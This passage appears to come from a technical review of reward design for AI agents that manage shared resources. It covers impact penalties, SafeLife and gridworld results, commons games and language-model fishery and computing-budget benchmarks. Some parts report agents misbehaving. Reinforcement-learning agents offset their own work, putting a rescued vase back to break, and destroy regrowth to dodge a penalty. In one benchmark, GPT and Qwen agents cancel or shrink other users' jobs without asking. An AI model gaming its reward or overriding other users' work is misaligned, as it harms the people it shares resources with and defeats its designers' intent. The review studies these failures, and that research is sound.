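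They trained three standard algorithms with each objective, repeated the training 50 times and tested the policies over ten simulated years. With all three algorithms, the Gini version had a lower total than the sum, but the species were more evenly balanced and the worse-off species did better. The function was meant to produce this trade-off, and the experiment shows that ordinary algorithms can learn it in a small problem. The environment had only two objectives and five actions, while the Nile problem has four objectives and the forest agent chooses among 25 actions.

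As with max-min, the result depends on the units, and the number of otters and the density of abalone have no natural common unit. A predator and its prey also don't need equal scores to survive, so a minimum viable population for each species might be a better target.

The reward in this experiment doesn't depend on the action either, only on the populations. It therefore includes no penalty for the expense of anti-poaching patrols, or for culling otters beyond the effect on the population scores. A conservation agency with a limited budget, or one that objects to killing an endangered animal, would have to add those penalties to the reward vector before it could use the result.

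## Penalising side effects that nobody listed

Prices, limits and separate objectives work only for harms that somebody has named. If the designer of the pumping agent doesn't know about the wetland, there is no damage term to price or cap. An impact penalty tries to cover such harms by charging the agent for changing its surroundings in general:

reward = task reward − β × deviation of the current state from a baseline state

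The baseline is the state the designer compares the world with, such as its state on the day the agent started work. The weight β sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid a change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat the baseline and the measure of deviation as separate choices. They show that a poor choice can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

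### Measuring what the agent can still do

The three best-known proposals measure deviation by comparing what the agent could still achieve from the current state with what it could achieve from the baseline. Simply counting the things that have changed would penalise pushing a box across a room about as much as wedging it permanently in a corner.

Relative reachability makes this comparison for states. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the highest expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The deviation is

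average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

In an older measure, the penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. Any irreversible change received the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases was penalised no more than breaking one. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty when the agent loses access to more states.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. The penalised reward is

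R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The future-task reward rests on the idea that the agent may later have to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add this term to the reward:

β × D × sum over future tasks i of F(i) × expected γ^N(i)

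F(i) is the probability of future task i, which is to reach a particular state, and N(i) is the number of steps needed to reach it. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In a second version, the agent gets full credit for a future task if it could finish as quickly as an agent that had done nothing so far. The exponent in this version is the larger of the two agents' step counts.

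In the aquifer example, "do nothing" means leaving the pumps off, which keeps a High water table High and restores a Low one. The single auxiliary reward is 1 for every year that starts High, and the two possible future tasks, reaching High and reaching Low, are equally likely. The next table shows the agent's penalty for one year of heavy pumping from a High table, before multiplying by β, λ or D. The last column is for an aquifer that never recovers.

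| Penalty | Recovers after a year's rest | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, γ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability, γ = 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Attainable utility, γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Future tasks, γ = 0.9, own abilities only | 0 | 0.45 |
| Future tasks, γ = 0.9, compared with doing nothing | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The agent gains 13 by depleting the aquifer. The attainable utility penalty is 0.9λ every year if the aquifer can recover, which adds up to 9λ over ten discounted years, or 9λ once if it can't. In both cases, light pumping is better when λ is above 1.44. An auxiliary reward of 1 for every *Low* year would give the same 0.9, because the formula counts gains as well as losses. This helps explain how random goals can protect something that nobody listed, since draining an aquifer changes the value of almost any goal that involves water.

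The zero penalties are a problem, though. With no discounting, relative reachability gives no penalty for a Low water table that the agent could restore, even if it never does. The simple future-task reward also gives no penalty, because it assigns equal probability to a future manager wanting either level.

### A lake that rises in the wet season

Suppose an agent takes over the gates of a lake that stands at 2 metres and naturally rises to 5 metres in the wet season. Each month, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every metre between the lake's level and the baseline.

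With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalised 3 a month for the lake's natural rise. Even an agent with no task would open the gates and hold the lake at 2 metres to avoid this penalty. Fish that spawn in the flooded margins would lose their breeding season. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In their test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, and an agent walks past on its way to a goal. With no penalty, the agent mostly left the sushi alone. With a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty measured from the starting state, it took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

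The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In the wet season, the lake would be at 5 metres. The agent receives no penalty for leaving the lake alone and a penalty of 3 a month for draining it, so it no longer has a reason to interfere.

But this baseline can reward the agent for undoing its own work, which is called offsetting. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for lowering the lake to 4 metres ahead of a storm, then a penalty of 1 for each month the lake stays below its natural level. It can collect the 10, then avoid further penalties by letting the lake refill before the storm arrives. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back and let it break.

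A stepwise inaction baseline compares each state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its most recent action. Lowering the lake incurs a penalty of 1, once. If the lake would then stay at 4 metres by itself, keeping it there adds no penalty and refilling it adds another 1, so the agent leaves it at 4 metres.

The drawback is that the agent has no reason to repair damage it has already been penalised for. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards, so it leaves the door open. An agent that opens a sluice to let a boat through would likewise leave it open while the marsh behind it drained. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with inaction from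 the start, and rewarding the agent for every step in which the task's benefit lasts. The town would reward the agent for each month the lake stays at 4 metres, so the agent would lose that reward if it refilled the lake.

In a drought, the lake might reach only 3 metres even if the agent did nothing. If the baseline is an average wet season, when the lake reaches 5 metres, the agent is penalised for the missing 2 metres and may hold back water that farms downstream need. The baseline should instead use the rain that actually fell. In a simulator this means reusing the random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it elsewhere. For a lake, measured inflow and a water-balance model would give a rough estimate.

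Fish and forests raise the same issues because they regrow. If an agent takes over the fishery from the first section when the stock is down to 1, a starting-state penalty penalises it for the stock's recovery, and it can avoid the penalty by catching the new fish. The inaction baseline is an unfished stock of 10, so the deviation is 9 at a stock of 1 and 5 at a stock of 5. This correctly ranks a stock of 5 as better than a stock of 1, but it also penalises the most productive sustainable fishery every year.

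A stepwise baseline that looks only one year ahead wrongly penalises the agent less for holding the stock close to collapse than for holding it at a higher level. Holding the stock at 5 takes a catch of 1 a year, and skipping that catch would leave 1 more fish. Holding it at 1 takes a catch of only 0.36, so the penalty is about a third as large. Designers can correct this with an inaction rollout, which simulates several further years without fishing from the states with and without the catch, and adds up the differences. In this fishery, the penalty is larger for the overfished stock only if the rollout covers at least seven years. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) list the length of the rollout as an unsolved problem, because the penalty misses any harm that appears later.

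### Early tests in gridworlds

The first experiments used small maps of at most a hundred or so cells. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) put a box in an agent's way. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 per step. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where nothing could move it again, while a slightly longer one left it movable. A score hidden from the agent subtracted 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall. A2C and Rainbow, two leading algorithms of the time, learned to earn high rewards but ignored whether the box could be moved back. Neither had an impact penalty, so the result shows only that the problem arises without one.

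Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer route almost every time, whichever baseline they used. However, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β for each task that did best on the hidden score, which a designer facing an unlisted harm does not have. In the future-task experiments, the researchers instead used the largest β that still let the agent complete its task, which requires no knowledge of the harm.

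Those experiments also included a harder puzzle with three coins and three boxes. An agent with no penalty left all three boxes stuck. So did an agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state, because collecting the first coin made that impossible. An agent with the future-task reward left an average of 1.04 boxes stuck when a neural network estimated the reward, while the exact calculation ran out of memory. In the sushi task, the network version interfered 0.64 times per run without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

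### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses larger levels, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent has to build some patterns or remove others. Green patterns are fragile and stay damaged if the agent disturbs them. In some levels, "spawners" keep producing yellow cells, which grow back after a disturbance, so SafeLife is the closest of these tests to managing a renewable resource.

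The agents trained with PPO and received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows averages over 100 levels, each played ten times, as shares of the maximum possible.

| Task | Charge per cell | Task completed | Green disruption | Yellow disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, nothing regrows | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | none present |
| Build, nothing regrows | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | none present |
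| Remove, yellow regrows | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove, yellow regrows | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Remove, yellow regrows | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Remove, yellow regrows | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The penalty worked moderately well in levels where nothing regrew. In levels where yellow cells regrew, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disruption to those cells from 0.09, about what random variation alone produces, to 0.91. The agent destroyed new growth to keep the level as it had been at the start. Its average run lengthened from 131 steps to 988, close to the limit of 1,000. At a penalty of 1.5, the agent did almost no damage but also completed almost none of its task. In a separate task of finding the exit, a penalty of only 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

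Turner and colleagues then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary reward, so nobody had to choose a goal. The next table compares agents trained this way with agents trained by PPO without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
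|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Remove, few green cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build, yellow cells regrow | 111% | 39% |

On all four tasks these agents earned more reward than agents with a starting-state penalty, which usually earned none on the last task. But the starting-state penalty prevented more damage on the second and third tasks, where nothing regrows. The results for attainable utility also vary a good deal. On the first task, it had 28% of PPO's side effects in one set of runs and just over half in a later set with different levels. The agents were tested on the eight levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to rise when training covered more levels. The score counts only damage to green cells, so the 39% does not show how the agent treated the cells that regrow. When Turner and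 colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

A more recent test shows that an impact penalty can prevent an agent from rescuing someone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) draws on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. In one layout, a vat with a person inside stands on the agent's shortest route. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to get past, which freed the person in 98.7% of runs. An agent with a side-effect penalty freed the person in only 0.3% of runs. Adding a reward for improving the other person's situation raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. Where nobody was trapped, the agent with both the penalty and the reward still left 99.2% of vats intact.

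A water agent with only an impact penalty might likewise leave a gate closed when fish are stranded in a drying channel. Tong's remedy would be hard to apply there because their agent learns that vats are bad by getting trapped in them itself, and a pump controller has no similar experience of a drought.

### Breakage and slow depletion

Relative reachability and attainable utility penalties are better suited to irreversible damage from a single action, such as flooding the only nesting island in a lake, than to slow depletion. The flooding immediately reduces the agent's options, so the penalty applies at once.

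An aquifer that holds 100 units of water and never refills has 101 possible states, one for each level from 0 to 100. Each unit pumped puts one more level permanently out of reach, so stepwise relative reachability penalises every unit equally, by β/101. If a spring fails when the level drops below 40, the unit that makes it fail carries the same penalty as the first. Attainable utility can do better if one of the auxiliary rewards depends on the spring. The agent then receives no penalty for the first 60 units, because it could still stop in time, and the full penalty for losing the spring on the 61st. This requires the agent to know where the threshold is, and hydrologists often don't know that themselves.

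A stock that can recover gets even less protection. Fishing a population down from 9 to 1 leaves every level reachable, so undiscounted relative reachability gives no penalty until the last fish is gone. Discounting adds a small penalty because an unfished stock of 1 takes 11 years to grow back to 9. At a discount factor of 0.99, the reachability of 9 falls only from 1 to 0.90.

Inaction rollouts have a related flaw, because they assume that the agent stops after its current action. In the aquifer example, the rollout from a Low water table shows it recovering within a year, so Krakovna and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of 0.005β for each year of heavy pumping. If the aquifer can't recover, the formula gives a single penalty of 0.5β. As a result, β must be above 260 to protect an aquifer that can recover, but only above 26 to protect one that can't, even though constant heavy pumping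 leaves the wetland equally dry in both cases.

A simpler measure seems better for slow depletion. It is the difference between the actual stock and the stock that a model predicts there would be if nothing had been extracted since the agent took over. This difference grows as the damage accumulates. The measure also encourages offsetting, which is mostly welcome here because the agent gains by letting the aquifer refill. The designer has to specify the water level, but not the wetland, the neighbours' wells or anything else that depends on it.

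### Objections to impact penalties

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. A car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will crash. Keeping a dam's gates shut during a flood is also unsafe. With a stepwise baseline, the flood is the default outcome, so the agent is not penalised for damage the flood would have done anyway. A dam operator could use the existing release rules as the baseline instead, but someone must already have written safe rules.

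Impact penalties also apply whether a change is good or bad. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because a high λ shuts the plant down and a low one still favours the toxic reaction. If the agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

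The designer could give more weight to the changes that matter, but that would bring back much of the work the penalty was meant to avoid. Naiff and Goel similarly conclude that a useful measure must reflect what people care about, because any action rearranges vast numbers of atoms and small actions can change the weather months later. They think such a measure may still be easier to specify than people's full values, since people who disagree about whether draining a marsh is good can agree that it is a large change.

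They also warn that a powerful agent can do great damage while keeping its own abilities intact, and those abilities are what reachability and attainable utility measure. For example, an agent that controls a pipeline from a distant river could refill the aquifer at any time. Draining the aquifer would hardly reduce what the agent can achieve, even though it would dry out the wetland.

The weight is also difficult to set. A cautious designer would start with a penalty so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its job. Both reviews note that the useful range may be narrow, so that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing useful to causing harm. The designer would see that the job is getting done and might miss the harm, particularly if it takes decades to appear.

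### Counting other people's losses

To count the welfare of others instead of the agent's own abilities, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use this reward when everyone acts at the same time:

α₁ × own reward + sum over others i of αᵢ × expected reward of i

The expected reward is an average over the rewards that person i might plausibly have, so the agent doesn't need to know exactly what others want. The "caring coefficients" α set how much each party counts. In one experiment, two agents needed the same key to build a box. When the first agent considered only its own reward, it left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it when the coefficient was above 1/90. The combined score rose from −147 to −58. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent let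 the second go first, which left the combined score unchanged.

In the aquifer example, the agent's return from heavy pumping is 73 − 27α, where α is the weight given to the people who depend on the wetland. The agent pumps lightly if α is above 13/27, or about 0.48. Unlike the reachability measures, this reward penalises every Low year whether or not the aquifer could recover, so it handles slow depletion well. It also lets the agent improve things for others rather than just leave them alone.

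The method requires someone to know roughly who the others are and what they could lose. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not say how to obtain realistic estimates, and they note that different parties' rewards may be on very different scales. The sum has no term for a wetland that nobody knows about. The method is useful when the designer knows that other people draw on the aquifer but can't say exactly how pumping would affect each of them.

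### Learning about side effects from feedback

Another approach lets people point out side effects after they have seen them. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed in 2020 that the agent learn a separate penalty from this feedback and treat it as a second objective. As Lindner and colleagues describe the method, the agent minimises side effects while staying close to the best performance on its task. The objectives are ordered lexicographically, with the task first and the environment second, and the slack sets how far task performance may fall below its best.

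In the aquifer example the best return is 73, so a slack of 13 allows light pumping, which returns 60, and saves the wetland. With a slack of 12, constant heavy pumping is the only allowed rule that takes one fixed action at each water level. With this method the designer doesn't have to choose a β, but the slack has a similar threshold, and the designer has to set the slack without knowing what the wetland needs.

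Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, list three weaknesses of learning from feedback. The agent's description of the state may leave out whatever the side effect depends on. Changing the policy may mean taking the system out of service and testing it again. And some side effects occur under any policy, as when a robot must push a dirty box across a room carpeted from wall to wall. They suggest that people change the environment instead, for example by moving a rug out of the robot's path. Similarly, a water agency could move a well away from a spring without changing the agent that controls pumping.

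Feedback works best when the damage is quick and visible. Someone who sees a dirty rug can report it the same day, and the agent can link the report to its action. A wetland may take twenty years to dry out, and by then thousands of pumping decisions have contributed. For slow depletion, people would have to judge forecasts instead, for example by comparing maps of the predicted water table under different pumping policies.

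## When several agents draw on the same resource

Most aquifers lie under more than one farm, and most fisheries have more than one fleet. A reward that leads a sole owner to conserve a stock can lead several users to deplete it, because when one user takes less, most of the benefit goes to the others.

### One fish and five fleets

Suppose each fish left in the water this year becomes two next year. A sole owner with a discount factor of 0.9 leaves the fish, because two fish next year are worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 fish now. If N fleets share next year's catch equally, the fleet that left the fish gets only 1.8/N.

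| Fleets | Value of catching the fish now | Value to the same fleet of leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.36 |

With two or more fleets, each does better by catching a fish than by leaving it. Raising the discount factor does little to change this for two fleets and nothing for five. Even at γ = 1, a fleet that leaves a fish gets exactly 1 when there are two fleets, the same as from catching it, and only 0.4 when there are five. Yet if all five fleets left one fish each, the five fish would become ten and each fleet would get two, worth 1.8 to it now at γ = 0.9.

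The calculation assumes that the fleets catch the extra fish next year and split them equally. It also assumes that the stock left after fishing is below half the lake's capacity, so it has room to double. Above that level, another fish left in the water adds nothing to next year's stock, and even a sole owner would catch it.

The result changes if the other fleets' catches don't depend on the stock. Suppose four fleets take 10 tons each every year. If the fifth fleet takes an extra ton now, it has to take two tons less next year to bring the stock back. It bears the whole loss, so it compares a gain of 1 with a discounted loss of 1.8, as a sole owner would. Fixed individual quotas can therefore make restraint worthwhile even without fines, as long as the other fleets keep to theirs and enough fish remain for everyone's quota.

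### Two farms on one aquifer

Sharing can also cause depletion when each user would prefer to conserve. In one variant of the aquifer example, heavy pumping from a Low water table earns only 4 a year, and a sole farm with γ = 0.9 keeps the table High. Suppose two identical farms now share that aquifer, each earns the same profits as before, and heavy pumping by either one lowers the table. Once it is Low, both pump heavily. Starting from High, one farm's return depends on what both do:

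| This farm | Other farm pumps lightly | Other farm pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps lightly | 60 | 42 |
| Pumps heavily | 46 | 46 |

If the other farm pumps lightly, this farm should too. If the other pumps heavily, the water table will fall anyway, so this farm should take its 10 in the first year. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither farm can gain by changing only its own policy, but each farm ends up 14 worse off when both pump heavily than when both pump lightly.

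A depleted aquifer is harder to restore. Each farm gets a return of 40 by pumping from the Low table forever. Each would get 54 if both rested for a year and then pumped lightly, but a farm that rests alone gives up a reward of 4 and the table stays Low. The rewards already include every cost to the farms, and the discount factor is high enough that a sole owner would let the aquifer recover. But neither farm has a reason to expect the other to hold back.

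### Agents that learned to deplete a commons

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) tested what self-interested agents learn when they share a resource. The agents collect apples in a simple video game, and each is rewarded only for the apples it collects. Apples regrow faster where more of them remain. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of regrowing an apple if more than four apples are nearby, and a 1% chance if one or two are. With none nearby, the chance is zero, so an area stripped bare stays bare until the game restarts after 1,000 steps.

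An agent playing alone learned to harvest efficiently without destroying its supply of apples. In the first of three phases, which lasted about 900 games, agents in groups were unskilled, and plenty of apples remained throughout each game. In the second, they became good at finding apples and stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

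After about 1,500 games the totals began to recover, because the agents learned to attack each other. Each agent could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps. Firing it earned nothing directly, but it left fewer agents picking apples, so the trees had time to recover. The total eventually rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the apples much less sustainably.

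In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. That agent drove the others out of part of the map, harvested there sustainably and collected more apples than they did, while the others depleted the rest. When all the agents had beams and the map had walled areas with a single entrance, some agents took over an area and inequality rose. Only the agents that held territory regained a sole owner's incentive to harvest sustainably.

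Individual agents' scores would not have shown these changes, so Perolat and colleagues also measured the group's total, how equally the agents shared it, how often agents were out of the game, and the average time at which they collected apples. The last measure drops when agents strip the map early. A water agency that trains several pumping agents could similarly measure the average year in which farms earn their profits.

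### Language models in a shared fishery

An agent based on a language model can talk to the other users and read an explanation of how the stock grows. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether this is enough to prevent overuse. In its fishery, five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

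The growth rule is the same as in the calculation with five fleets. Starting from a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, each gets about 20. GovSim also has a pasture and a polluted river with the same mathematics. Across the three, the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months was:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months |
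|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 7% |

Smaller models usually exhausted the resource in the first month. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

Conversation reduced overuse, which rose by about 22% when the researchers stopped four of the better models from talking. In most conversations, the agents agreed on limits at or below what the resource could replace. Like fixed quotas, such limits also change the incentive if the agents believe that the others will keep to them. But the agreements were fragile. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent roughly halved.

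Much of the overuse seems to have come from poor reasoning rather than a conflict of interest. When asked to choose a catch on their own, the models chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Piatti and colleagues therefore tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" It told the agents that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. This made the resource last four months longer on average. The prompt also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so that number may have helped as much as the moral idea.

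*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model and added some models. The table shows how many months the fish lasted on average.

| Model | Standard instructions | With "if everyone takes more" added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
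| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |

With the added sentence, four models that had failed to keep the fish alive succeeded completely, but the two weakest did not improve. The sentence also helped GPT-4o, which had already kept the fish alive but had fished too cautiously under the standard instructions. Its catch rose from 59% of what the lake could yield to 97%.

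In mixed groups with the standard instructions, four DeepSeek-V3 agents could make up for one GPT-4o-mini agent. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, the others asked it to take 10 tons, and it did. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the fish lasted the year in only one of three runs, and with three, the fish were gone after the first month, because the agents could not talk until they had fished once. A rule announced before the first catch might have prevented this.

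The scenario described in the instructions also mattered. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house where residents must remove rubbish, keeping the mathematics the same. Eight of the eleven models then lasted the full year in every run, compared with three in the fishery. Designers therefore can't assume a model that shares one resource well will do the same with a mathematically identical one.

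### An energy reserve that nobody protected

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested newer models without letting the agents talk to each other. In each run, four copies of one model each managed a household with solar power and a battery. Together, the households needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) more each night than they produced. The agents could request energy from a shared 60 kWh reserve, switch off some appliances, or buy from the grid. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full. The researchers told each agent to keep its own household supplied and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but did not ask it to protect the reserve.

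The researchers changed how fast the reserve refilled and measured how far it fell below half of its capacity, averaged over 24 rounds. A score of 0 means the reserve never fell below half, and 1 means it was always empty. For comparison, they calculated what self-interested households would do with two discount factors.

| Fastest refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Self-interested, γ = 0.90 | Self-interested, γ = 0.95 |
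|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

All three models overdrew the reserve when it refilled too slowly to meet their needs, but not otherwise. At the slowest refill rate, 29 of 30 runs left it practically empty. Because of their earlier use, the households bought at least 93% of their grid electricity in the second half of the run.

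The depletion was avoidable. A planner choosing one policy for all four households would have kept the reserve at least half full, and so would self-interested households with γ = 0.95. Unlike the patient fleets in the fish calculation, which still overfish, patient households conserve because they can't use more than their own demand and because switching off appliances costs half as much as buying from the grid. The benchmark also makes each household commit to one policy permanently, so a household that draws too much faces an empty reserve later.

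The models' results resemble those of less patient households, but they don't show that the models discounted the future. Poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same results. More reasoning helped only one model. At the slowest refill rate, it cut Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.10, left Grok's about the same and did not significantly change GPT's.

### One agent per user or one for everyone

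If several agents fail to coordinate, a designer could let one agent act for all the users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares the two arrangements in 77 scenarios with recent models. In a team, each user has an agent, and the agents can message each other. In the alternative, a single coordinator agent receives every user's request. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget that can't cover all their jobs. Others involve a queue for software changes, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings.

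| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue | Share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user had a special request, such as paying more than an even share. The coordinator met this request about twice as often as the teams did.

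As computing teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. About four to seven times per run, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a designer who looked only at the group's total would have favoured the interference. Opus 5 never interfered this way, and it divided the results more evenly among users.

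Messages didn't always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages, when they could still share notes about patients, and in about 70% with them. In the group orders, agents almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but about half the time that agent placed the order before the message arrived.

Simple changes closed many of the gaps, though each worked only in its own setting. Computing teams of 4 and 8 outperformed the coordinator after gaining an agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank jobs by value. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams from 71% to 95%. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages corrected 73% of the orders that Opus 5 teams had previously got wrong, compared with 46% for retrying alone.

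None of these resources regrows at a rate that depends on how much is left, so the experiment tests how agents divide a limited supply rather than whether they preserve it. A coordinator also has more information, because it sees every request from the start. One agent for the whole aquifer seems the better starting point for farms that trust each other with their data, but competing farms may not agree to it.

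### Learning what to tax

When users keep separate agents, a regulator can charge each agent for the harm it does to the others, much as a designer can charge a single agent for damage to a wetland. With five fleets, a fleet that catches a fish now deprives the other four of 4/5 of 1.8, or 1.44. If the fleet pays 1.44 for each fish, catching one leaves it with 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, while leaving the fish is worth 0.36. Leaving the fish is therefore better by 0.8, the same margin as for a sole owner, who compares 1.8 with 1. When more than half of the lake's capacity would remain after fishing, the tax should be zero, because catching another fish then does the others no harm.

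The right tax therefore changes with the state of the resource, and calculating it requires a model of how the stock grows. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, trained a planner to learn the taxes instead. At each step the planner sees the whole state and every agent's action. It sets a tax rate for each agent and decides what share of the money collected each one gets back:

new reward = own reward − tax rate × own reward + share × all tax collected

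The agents learn from these new rewards. The planner's own reward is the sum of the agents' original rewards, and a penalty encourages the planner to give out about as much reward as it takes away.

In one test, an agent had to pull a lever and lose 1 point before another could open a door and earn 10. Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed, because pulling the lever lowered the reward of the agent that did it. With the planner, they reached the best possible total of 9 in a single step. In Cleanup, a harder test, agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the water, but agents earn nothing for cleaning it. With two agents, the planner brought the total close to the best possible, and with five it did better than the three other methods tested. In one game with five agents, two only picked apples, two split their time between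 picking and cleaning, and one only cleaned. The planner reduced the pickers' rewards and increased the cleaner's.

Hua and colleagues prove that a planner that maximises the total will set taxes that match the harm, but the proof leaves out the influence that agents learning at the same time have on each other. The experiments are therefore the better evidence, though they involved at most five agents.

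### Setting prices for a fishery

A regulator could also change the price that users get for what they take. In *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2023) simulated fishing fleets that learn how much effort to put into each fish stock and sell their catches in a market. In the usual version, prices settle where supply equals demand. In the alternative, a learning policymaker sets them and is rewarded for goals such as the fleets' income, fairness, the buyers' welfare and a sustainable stock. A government could implement these prices by taxing or subsidising the difference from the market price.

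When fish were scarce, a policymaker that gave priority to sustainability protected them much better than the market did:

| | Market prices | Policymaker's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at its lowest, compared with an unfished stock | 97.3% lower | 63.3% lower |
| Runs in which the fish died out | 9.79% | 2.24% |
| Shortest run, out of 500 steps | 48 steps | 258 steps |

The policymaker did about as well as the market on the other goals. But the stock fell on average to little more than a third of its natural level, and about one run in 45 still ended in permanent collapse. A regulator that could not accept this risk would also need to limit the catch.

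In the full version of the paper, Danassis and colleagues (2021) also show that market prices can lead a sole owner to exhaust a stock. If buyers have much more money to spend now than they will have later, today's price is so high that the owner's best policy is to fish at full effort. The owner's incentive to conserve therefore depends on fish keeping their value. If the price halved next year, the fish in the opening calculation would be worth 0.9 to its owner instead of 1.8, so the owner would catch it now.

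### Dividing what users put back

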